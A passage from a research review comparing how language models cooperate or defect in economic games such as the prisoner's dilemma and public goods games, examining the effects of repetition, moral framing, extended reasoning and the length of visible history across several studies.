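| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso identifies three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did about the same. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its decisions through round 9 and then defected every time. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Models from the same developer don't always follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like the Gemini models.

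Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is a sensible way to earn points. In the standard version of the game, a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Backward induction leads to defection from the first round only if both players reason that way, and a tit-for-tat player just copies its partner's previous move.

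Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they cite fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in the last round. But Opus 4.6 may have kept following a rule close to tit-for-tat through the final round. Its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, and throughout the games it nearly always copied its opponent's previous move. Affonso concedes that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction. Asking them which action would earn more in round 10 would help to separate the two explanations.

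Opus's overall cooperation rate of 71.5% is compatible with cooperating whenever its partner does. Even tit-for-tat would cooperate in only nearly 80% of rounds against the 13 programs that Affonso used in the prisoner's dilemma, because some of them defect often.

Models that keep cooperating to the end are more exposed to exploitation in the last round. If Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in round 10 against Gemini 3 Pro, it would earn 0 points and Gemini would earn 5. Affonso describes only these models as robust to last-round exploitation, which is true in the sense that their partners don't risk a final betrayal.

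The survey also sorts models by how they respond to a partner's last move. It calls most Claude models strict reciprocators, and it calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperate after a defection. This distinction depends on very few choices, since Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. The survey also labels GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator, although the model meets the survey's criteria for a grudge-holder.

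Both groups differ much more clearly from GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected, so a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

### One round or many

Tewolde and colleagues used the same models, payoffs and instruction to maximize points in one-shot and repeated games, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much repetition alone matters. In their prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative choice adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the cooperation rate equals the average payoff minus 1. The average payoff in the one-shot game was 1.10, so the models cooperated about 10% of the time. Most of that came from GPT-4o, one of the six models, which cooperated half the time and so added about 8 percentage points to the overall rate.

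In the repeated version, the average payoff was 1.77, which means a cooperation rate of 77%, with later rounds counting for less. In the three-player public goods game, the rate rose from about 3% to 33%. Most models gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, which makes sense when another round is likely.

Repetition therefore explains much of the conflict between the two studies. The choice of models explains less, since the studies also conflict on the two models they share. Extended reasoning also seems to matter little here. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot games with and without it, and in Affonso's survey Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without.

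The stated goal may explain some of the remaining difference. The last round of a ten-round game resembles a one-shot game. The larger Gemini 3 models always defected in that round, much as Gemini 3 Flash did in the one-shot games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of last rounds but almost never in the one-shot games.

The missing instruction to maximize points, the nine rounds of shared history, or the wider mix of games in the survey could explain this difference. Neither study tested the same game with and without the instruction. Affonso planned to compare different goals, cover stories and personalities, but did not run those tests at scale.

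### The same dilemmas inside moral stories

The story around a game can suggest what the player ought to do, even without an instruction. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models no explicit goal in MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which the cooperative action is also the ethical one.

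One story is a prisoner's dilemma in which the model plays the head of a technology company that is training a language model, and must decide whether to use data that violates people's privacy. The company and its competitor are competing for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the number of new users to 60, and each gets 30.

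The other two stories concern business partners who have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and competitors who can make a cleaning product in a cheap but polluting way. Backmann and colleagues also used a neutral version with no moral story. The partner either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the set-ups, the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The researchers ran each of the 32 resulting combinations five times with each of nine models.

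All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories. The table averages the share of cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma with the share of its endowment that the model contributed in the public goods game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
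| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Averaged over the models, cooperation rose from 17% to 41%, which lowered payoffs. The rise is strong evidence that the setting of a dilemma can change a model's choice, but weaker evidence of concern for the other player. Violating privacy harms users and pollution harms the environment, so a model may cooperate for the sake of people who aren't playing.

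But most models cooperated most in the contract story, where only the business partner stood to lose, so concern for outsiders can't be the whole explanation. They cooperated least in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship may matter, since the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. The contract story also includes an explicit promise, which the others lack.

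Every model also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. For GPT-4o, this was partly because it often contributed some but not all of its money in the public goods game, an option the prisoner's dilemma does not offer. DeepSeek-R1 mostly contributed everything or nothing, so partial contributions explain little of its difference between the two games.

Models also differed in how much they responded to their partners. Backmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which features of the set-up best predicted each language model's choices. The best predictor for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the partner's behaviour, and the model mostly defected against partners who always defected. The best predictor for GPT-4o was whether the story involved a contract. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted to its partner in the public goods game, but in the prisoner's dilemma about polluting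 production it kept defecting even against a partner who always cooperated.

The researchers conclude that no model behaved morally throughout, but this depends on counting every defection as immoral, even defection against a partner who never cooperates. Since half of the partners always defected, a model that played tit-for-tat would have scored only slightly above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to that, at 55.8%. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3%, so it must often have cooperated with partners who always defected. A higher MoralSim score can therefore mean that a model is easier to exploit. In the polluting production story, however, cooperating with a defector still spares the environment some harm, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

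Rewording the prompts changed the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, in a test with three paraphrases of two set-ups. The paraphrases kept the story the same, so the test doesn't rule out the effects of labels and order found in other studies.

### Goals, stakes and language

Models don't necessarily cooperate when nobody tells them to maximize their points. In the neutral version of MoralSim, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 1% of the time, compared with 36.6% in Affonso's survey, which apparently gave no goal either. The two studies used different partners and games, and possibly different versions of the model. A prompt can also imply a goal without stating it. In the privacy story, for example, the model reads that its company earns a profit on every user, and GPT-4o justified violating privacy as a way to maximize profit.

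An explicit selfish goal doesn't always prevent cooperation either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* told five small open models that their only goal was to maximize their total points over 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Both models may have been favoring a letter or position rather than acting out of generosity or strategy, because the prompt listed the cooperative option first and labeled it "B" for blue.

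Instructions can also encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues mention two common methods, giving a model a prosocial persona and prompting it to think about the long term. They object that such prompts help only if the people deploying the model choose to use them. A user who wants an agent to get the best deal may well give it the opposite instructions.

The best evidence on how stakes affect cooperation comes from the MoralSim set-ups in which a payoff below a threshold could end the simulation. All the models cooperated less under that threat, though some still cooperated at the expense of survival. In the moral stories, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold in only 54% of rounds, compared with 100% in the neutral version. Qwen3-235B, which rarely cooperated, always stayed above it. The threat adds a consequence to low payoffs, so these results don't show how the models would behave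 if every payoff were multiplied by ten.

Less is known about how language affects cooperation. Affonso cites earlier research in which cooperation was sensitive to linguistic and cultural context, but the survey varied neither. *FAIRGAME* lets researchers look for such biases by changing the agents' languages and personalities while keeping the game the same.

The newest models in Affonso's survey are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their cooperation rates are a poor guide to later models because rates can change a lot between versions. GPT-5.4 cooperated 25 percentage points more than GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Sinishaw and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only against copies of themselves and with an instruction to maximize their own reward.

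## What longer reasoning does to the choice

Switching extended reasoning on or off made little difference in the studies by Affonso and by Tewolde and colleagues. But two earlier studies, both from 2025, found large differences and concluded that models cooperate less when they reason more.

In 2012, David Rand and colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and may act more selfishly after reflection, although other researchers dispute this. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) drew on this research to ask whether language models show the same pattern.

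### Adding reasoning steps to one model

GPT-4o played the one-shot, four-player public goods game described earlier, in which each player either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool that doubles. The prompt set no goal and described everything beyond the rules, including future interaction, as uncertain. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials.

Li and Shirado then made the model write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and did not recover with more. With 15 steps, it was 33%. Random choice would have produced about 50%, so the extra steps did more than make the model's choices random.

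In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and compared them. In the last step, it considered the uncertainty and chose to secure its own interest. Defection is the right answer for a player who wants only points, but the prompt didn't specify that goal. Writing out the reasoning may have helped GPT-4o work out the payoffs, or it may have led the model to adopt a selfish goal. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

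In a second test, researchers asked GPT-4o for an answer, then asked it to reflect on that answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. Its cooperation rate fell by 57.7%, which would reduce a rate of 96% to about 41%. But a request to answer again may imply that the first answer was wrong. Since nearly all the first answers were cooperative, any tendency to switch answers would look like growing selfishness.

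### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives 200. These payoffs are 100 times those in the earlier example. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none.

| Model | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
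|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Cooperation fell very sharply in the OpenAI and Google pairs. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation had little room to fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly every time in both dilemmas, with or without extended thinking.

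The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, so its result deserves extra weight. Both rows describe the same model, with reasoning switched on or off, and the effect is one of the smallest in the two dilemmas. GPT-4o and o1, by contrast, are separate models released seven months apart. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share training data and algorithms, but they could not check this.

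The prompts also listed the cooperative choice first, as "Option A", and other studies have found that some models favor the letter A or are influenced by the order of the options. If GPT-4o had such a bias, reasoning might have lowered its cooperation rate just by weakening that bias. A fixed preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13% of the time in one of the punishment games described below.

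The dictator game has no lettered options and is very hard to misread. It is a simple test of generosity, though not a social dilemma, since giving moves points without creating any. All four reasoning versions gave less, including Claude's, which is good evidence that reasoning can reduce giving. They still gave away between 28% and 42% of their points, whereas a player who cared only about its own points would give nothing.

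DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 28 points in the dictator game, where the partner gained exactly what R1 gave, but it never gave 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner would have gained 200. Selfishness alone does not explain both results. R1 may have given points in the dictator game because the partner started with nothing, or withheld them in the prisoner's dilemma because the choice was all or nothing. It may also have recognized the prisoner's dilemma and given the textbook answer.

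### Paying to punish

Three further games tested whether models would give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, the bargaining game that Bin Tareaf adapted, the model states the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. If it rejects an offer, both players get nothing. In the other two games, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from another player. In one, that player is a partner who gave the model nothing after the model gave 50 points. In the other, that player took points from someone else.

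| Model | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished own partner | Punished on behalf of someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |

The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in all three games, though the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the ultimatum game was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking also punished their own partners less, but they punished more in the other two games.

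Each game is played once, so a player who gives up points to punish someone gets nothing in return. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave up points in every trial to punish an offence against a stranger. Even o1 did so more than half the time. A player who consistently followed individual economic rationality, as Li and Shirado describe o1 doing, would never give up points to punish in these games.

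### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in every combination from all GPT-4o to all o1. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. They did not tell the models beforehand that there would be more than one round. After each round, they told each model in the prompt what the others had done and that it would play again with the same group.

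Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups made up only of o1. These figures appear to measure the group's gain over what its members would have had by keeping everything. With 40 decisions in ten rounds and a gain of 100 from each contribution, the largest possible gain is 4,000. The averages would then imply cooperation rates of about 98% and 19%, which fit the rates that Li and Shirado describe. Adding the 4,000 points that players could have kept brings the totals to 7,932 and 4,740, so o1's groups would have earned about 60% as much as GPT-4o's, rather than about a fifth.

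Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, because the rules guarantee that players who free-ride more earn more than the others in their group. If both GPT-4o players contribute and both o1 players don't, the pool grows from 200 to 400 points, and the GPT-4o players finish with 100 each and the o1 players with 200. Everyone would have finished with 200 if all four had contributed, so compared with full cooperation, the contributors lose half their points and the free-riders gain nothing.

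The models also influenced each other. GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the rounds, and it declined faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 became more cooperative when it played with GPT-4o, so its choices depended partly on what the others did. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. o1 also cooperated somewhat more in the one-shot game when players started with more points, although a purely self-interested player would have no reason to.

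### A choice between two kinds of group

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. They adapted a human experiment in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each copy picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

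Members of the group with sanctions can then use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

If all seven copies join the same group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. Keeping all 20 tokens therefore earns about 15.4 more than contributing them. If each of the other six copies spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is more than it gained by not contributing. But each copy would do better to leave the punishing to the others, because the punisher gives up its own token while the whole group benefits.

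The prompt described the rules and recent rounds but set no goal. The researchers reshuffled the labels identifying the other copies every round, so a copy could not track a particular player and retaliate later.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
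| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns of behaviour. The non-reasoning models, in the first four rows, became more cooperative and stayed that way. Contributions by o1-mini declined until they collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about the same amount whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection, but the researchers ran each of them only once because of the cost, so the evidence for this fourth pattern is limited.

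People in the original experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, almost as much as Llama-3.3-70B. But they punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A punishment destroys four tokens, including the one the punisher spends, while a reward only moves a token from one player to another.

### Why Llama contributed and o1-mini didn't

The reasons that models gave for their choices complicate the contrast between cooperative and selfish models. One o1-mini copy first joined the group with sanctions, to encourage contributions, and contributed half its tokens. Other copies punished it, and it ended the round down about 10.7 tokens. In the next round it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it was still free-riding in round 10. It had known the payoffs from the start but turned to free-riding only after this bad experience.

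Self-interest also appeared in Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning, which included the claim that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". On its own this claim is wrong, because in a full group the 20 tokens return only about 4.6 to the contributor. The reasoning also mentioned earning rewards and influencing the other copies, which could make contributing worthwhile over several rounds. The model's high contributions may therefore reflect a sound long-term strategy, concern for the group or a mistake about the payoffs.

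The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons for each contribution. Economic reasons appeared in 86% of the cooperative models' decisions and 92% of o1-mini's. The difference was much larger for arguments in favor of cooperation, which appeared in about 92% of the cooperative models' decisions and 28% of o1-mini's.

Llama-3.3-70B still contributed more than o1-mini when the multiplier, the starting tokens, the punishments or the story in the prompt changed, though each change was tested in a single run. Llama contributed at least 86% of its tokens in every case, while o1-mini contributed about half at most. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 made each contributed token worth more to the group, but o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens.

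These tests show that the two models differ consistently, but not that reasoning causes the difference. Llama and o1-mini come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning. The same objection applies even more strongly to *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, in which players must contribute for some time before anyone gets a return. Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride in this game, while Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but neither is a reasoning model.

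In the only comparison Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made within one model, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, contrary to their conclusion. However, its groups' average total payoffs fell from 660 tokens at low effort to 644 at medium and 554 at high, and punishment became more common relative to rewards.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning removes differences in training data, size and developer. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either naming an action at once or reasoning step by step first. The paper gives each pair's distance from mutual defection on a scale from 0 to 2. If both copies cooperate equally often, half that distance is their cooperation rate. The table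 below uses this conversion and adds comparisons from the other studies.

| Model | Game | Cooperation with little or no reasoning | Cooperation with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One-shot public goods game | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One-shot public goods game | 99% | 93% |
| Llama-3-70B | 50-round prisoner's dilemma | 100% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50-round prisoner's dilemma | 100% | about 15% |
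| Qwen2.5-32B | 50-round prisoner's dilemma | 100% | about 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Affonso's cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Affonso's cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One-shot dilemmas, told to maximize its points | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Reasoning can turn cooperation into defection. The largest falls in cooperation occurred in models that had cooperated almost every time when they answered directly. For the Llama and Qwen models, that cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so reasoning may have replaced a response to the words with a response to the payoffs. The prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so a model that reasoned about the game could take its conclusion from the prompt. When Llama-3-70B switched to defection, both copies' scores fell from 3 points a round to about 1.

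The form of the reasoning also mattered. When the same models reasoned in a private scratchpad, the three larger ones still cooperated about 42% to 67% of the time, with large differences between runs. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, cooperated about 22% of the time with a scratchpad, compared with about 2% without any reasoning.

The two pairs from Affonso's survey each had more than 1,000 trials, so a large effect of extended reasoning is unlikely in those games. But the versions without extended reasoning could still write some text before choosing, so the survey compared more reasoning with less. For DeepSeek, the survey found the opposite of Li and Shirado's result, with R1 cooperating 36.6% of the time and V3 31.0%. A model that thinks ahead has better reasons to cooperate in the survey's repeated games than in a one-shot game.

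### Newer reasoning models in a repeated game

Repetition may also explain why the newest comparison found no general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against computer programs. They first tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, then the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

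The newer models cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. Of the older models, Claude 3.5 had the highest rate, 57%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 43%. The reasoning models responded strongly to their partners. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but only 18% of the time with an extortionate program, which cooperated just enough to encourage its partner to cooperate while exploiting it. Free-riders would not have cooperated so much with the generous program, but a patient, self-interested player might have, and the models' explanations often mention the long-run payoff.

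De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models rely more on the partner's strategy. Their measure of effect size, which runs from 0 to 1, clearly supports this only for Google's models, where it rose from 0.32 to 0.86. It hardly changed for Claude (0.957 to 0.954) and fell slightly for OpenAI's models (0.717 to 0.685).

The researchers also used a harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant action. Bin Tareaf had given a similar test only to small models. In this game the older models cooperated about 60% of the time, sometimes defecting to match a partner's defection. The three reasoning models cooperated every time, which is good evidence that they respond to the payoffs and do not simply defect in any game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. This result also makes it more likely that GPT-5.2 worked out the payoffs when it defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games.

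The models still differed in the last round. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated when the prompt described the partner as cooperative, but not when it described the partner as competitive. All three are reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length does not determine whether a model exploits its partner in the last round.

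This study also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The two generations differ in training data, size and safety training, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompts also differed, because the newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones did not in the main runs.

### How training might produce the effect

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's first response cooperative, while reasoning techniques make the model more selfish. They trace some of those techniques to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive bias. They did not test this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it used extended thinking, which is evidence against a bias shared by all reasoning models.

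Alternatively, the model may already tend to defect before it writes any reasoning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* estimated which action Llama-3-8B favored after each of its 32 layers. The model favored defection for about three quarters of the layers. The estimated probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, but fell to 39% at the last layer. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise but a smaller final drop, and ended at 82%. However, the prompts showed a history of both players repeatedly defecting, so the early preference for defection may only reflect the repeated word "Defect" and not a judgement about the payoffs.

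Tewolde and colleagues found that recent non-reasoning models defect too. They suspect that developers now train all their models, including those that answer without visible reasoning, on reasoning written by earlier models. If so, a model could defect even with reasoning switched off, because it had learned from many examples that ended in defection. This is consistent with a result from De Melo and colleagues, who reduced the reasoning models' thinking budgets and found that the models still did better in the harmony game than the older generation.

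Comparisons that switch reasoning on and off may therefore miss much of the effect of reasoning training. De Melo and colleagues call for tests that vary the amount of reasoning in a fixed model, which would measure the effect of reasoning while the model answers. Measuring the effect of the training itself would require comparing the same model before and after that training, with both versions answering without written reasoning.

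## Repeated play and the effect of a longer history

Researchers test how the length of the history affects cooperation by varying how many past rounds a language model sees in its prompt. Several studies from 2026 found that models often cooperate less when they see more rounds.

### What theory predicts

A player with no memory can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability (*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*). Its partner then loses nothing by defecting. Remembering one round is enough to change this. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament using only the opponent's most recent action (*A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies*, 2011).

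A longer memory should help, or at least do no harm, since a player can ignore what it doesn't need. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In small groups, longer memories helped cooperation evolve, because players could match punishments more closely to past behaviour. In large groups, defection remained more common.

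Other theoretical work points the opposite way. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes a predicted "memory dilemma", in which simpler, less cooperative strategies invade a population of cooperative strategies with long memories. All these results concern which strategies do well in competition, so they don't predict how a particular language model will use a longer history.

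### From no visible history to 80 rounds

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *COOPSHIFT*, tested seven open models in four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and, depending on the run, could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximize their total long-run payoff. The models reasoned in writing before each choice. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

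The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the traveler's dilemma described earlier and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, only naming the highest number, 5, counted as cooperation. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. One player gets 20 for defecting against a cooperator, but the other gets only 6. Defection is therefore dominant for only one player, so the trust game doesn't fully meet the definition of a social dilemma.

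Cooperation should be easy to sustain in all four games, because the stated chance of another round is 99%. Grim trigger can sustain it when that chance is at least 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma and 5/8 in the trust game.

The table gives cooperation rates, in percent, for seven of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Visible rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
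|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods game | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
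| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

When they saw no previous rounds, all models cooperated less than 15% of the time in the trust game, and all except Mistral 7B cooperated less than 12% of the time in the public goods game. Rates in the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 3% to 82%. Seeing one or two previous rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, as theory predicts.

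Seeing more past rounds often lowered cooperation. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse and report it in 18 of the 28 combinations. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. Most of the fall came between three rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%). A five-round history is very short, so difficulty reading long prompts can't explain that drop.

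The 18 declines varied widely in size. As the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation fell by more than 30 percentage points in 12 of these combinations, but by only 3 points for Mistral 7B in the trust game.

Liu and colleagues describe the other ten combinations as immune, with cooperation of at least 95% at every history length. Their detailed results support this for nine of the ten, and only when at least two past rounds are visible. The exception, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, dipped to 90.2%. With no history, cooperation was between 3% and 54% in nine of the ten.

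Five of the ten immune cases are in the prisoner's dilemma, and the same model can be immune in one game but not in another. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round, but it almost never cooperated in the trust game when it could see 80.

"Immune" may also be too strong a word. In seven of the ten combinations, cooperation was at or very near 100% whenever the prompt included two or more past rounds. Those prompts therefore contained almost no defections, so these games hardly tested whether the models would keep cooperating after a defection.

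### How one defection can last

Liu and colleagues propose that an occasional defection, which can happen by chance, leads the partner to retaliate. In their explanation, a long visible history keeps both actions in the prompt for many rounds, where they influence later choices and lead to further defections.

In an invented example, players A and B each defect whenever they can see a past defection by the other. A defects by chance in round 3, and both happen to try cooperating again in rounds 6 and 7.

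| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Neither has seen a defection |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A defects by chance |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B responds to round 3 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | A responds to round 4, and B can still see round 3 |
| 6–7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both try to make peace |
| 8, two rounds visible | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both see only rounds 6 and 7 |
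| 8, 80 rounds visible | Defects | Defects | Both still see the earlier defections |

The players need two consecutive rounds without a defection to clear all defections from a two-round history, but 80 to clear them from an 80-round history, and each new defection restarts the count.

This result depends on how the players decide when to defect. If they defected only when the partner had defected in most of the visible rounds, a longer history would make them more forgiving, because one defection matters less among 80 rounds than among two. The memory curse therefore occurs only if models give past defections a lot of weight or continue whatever pattern they see.

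Gemma 3 12B's written reasoning in the trust game fits the second possibility. With two past rounds visible, it switched to cooperation after a defection, partly to break a predictable pattern. With 80 past rounds visible, it wrote in round 256 that it would "maintain the mirroring strategy" because its partner kept defecting. The partner was another copy of Gemma and may well have been defecting for the same reason.

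Differences between runs also suggest that early events can decide the outcome. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate averaged 34.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. These figures most likely mean that one run was almost fully cooperative and the other two had almost no cooperation.

Models that cannot communicate rarely return to cooperation after mutual defection. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona did so with a probability of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). When they could exchange messages, the probability rose to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), plausibly because a partner could then tell an accident from an attempt at exploitation.

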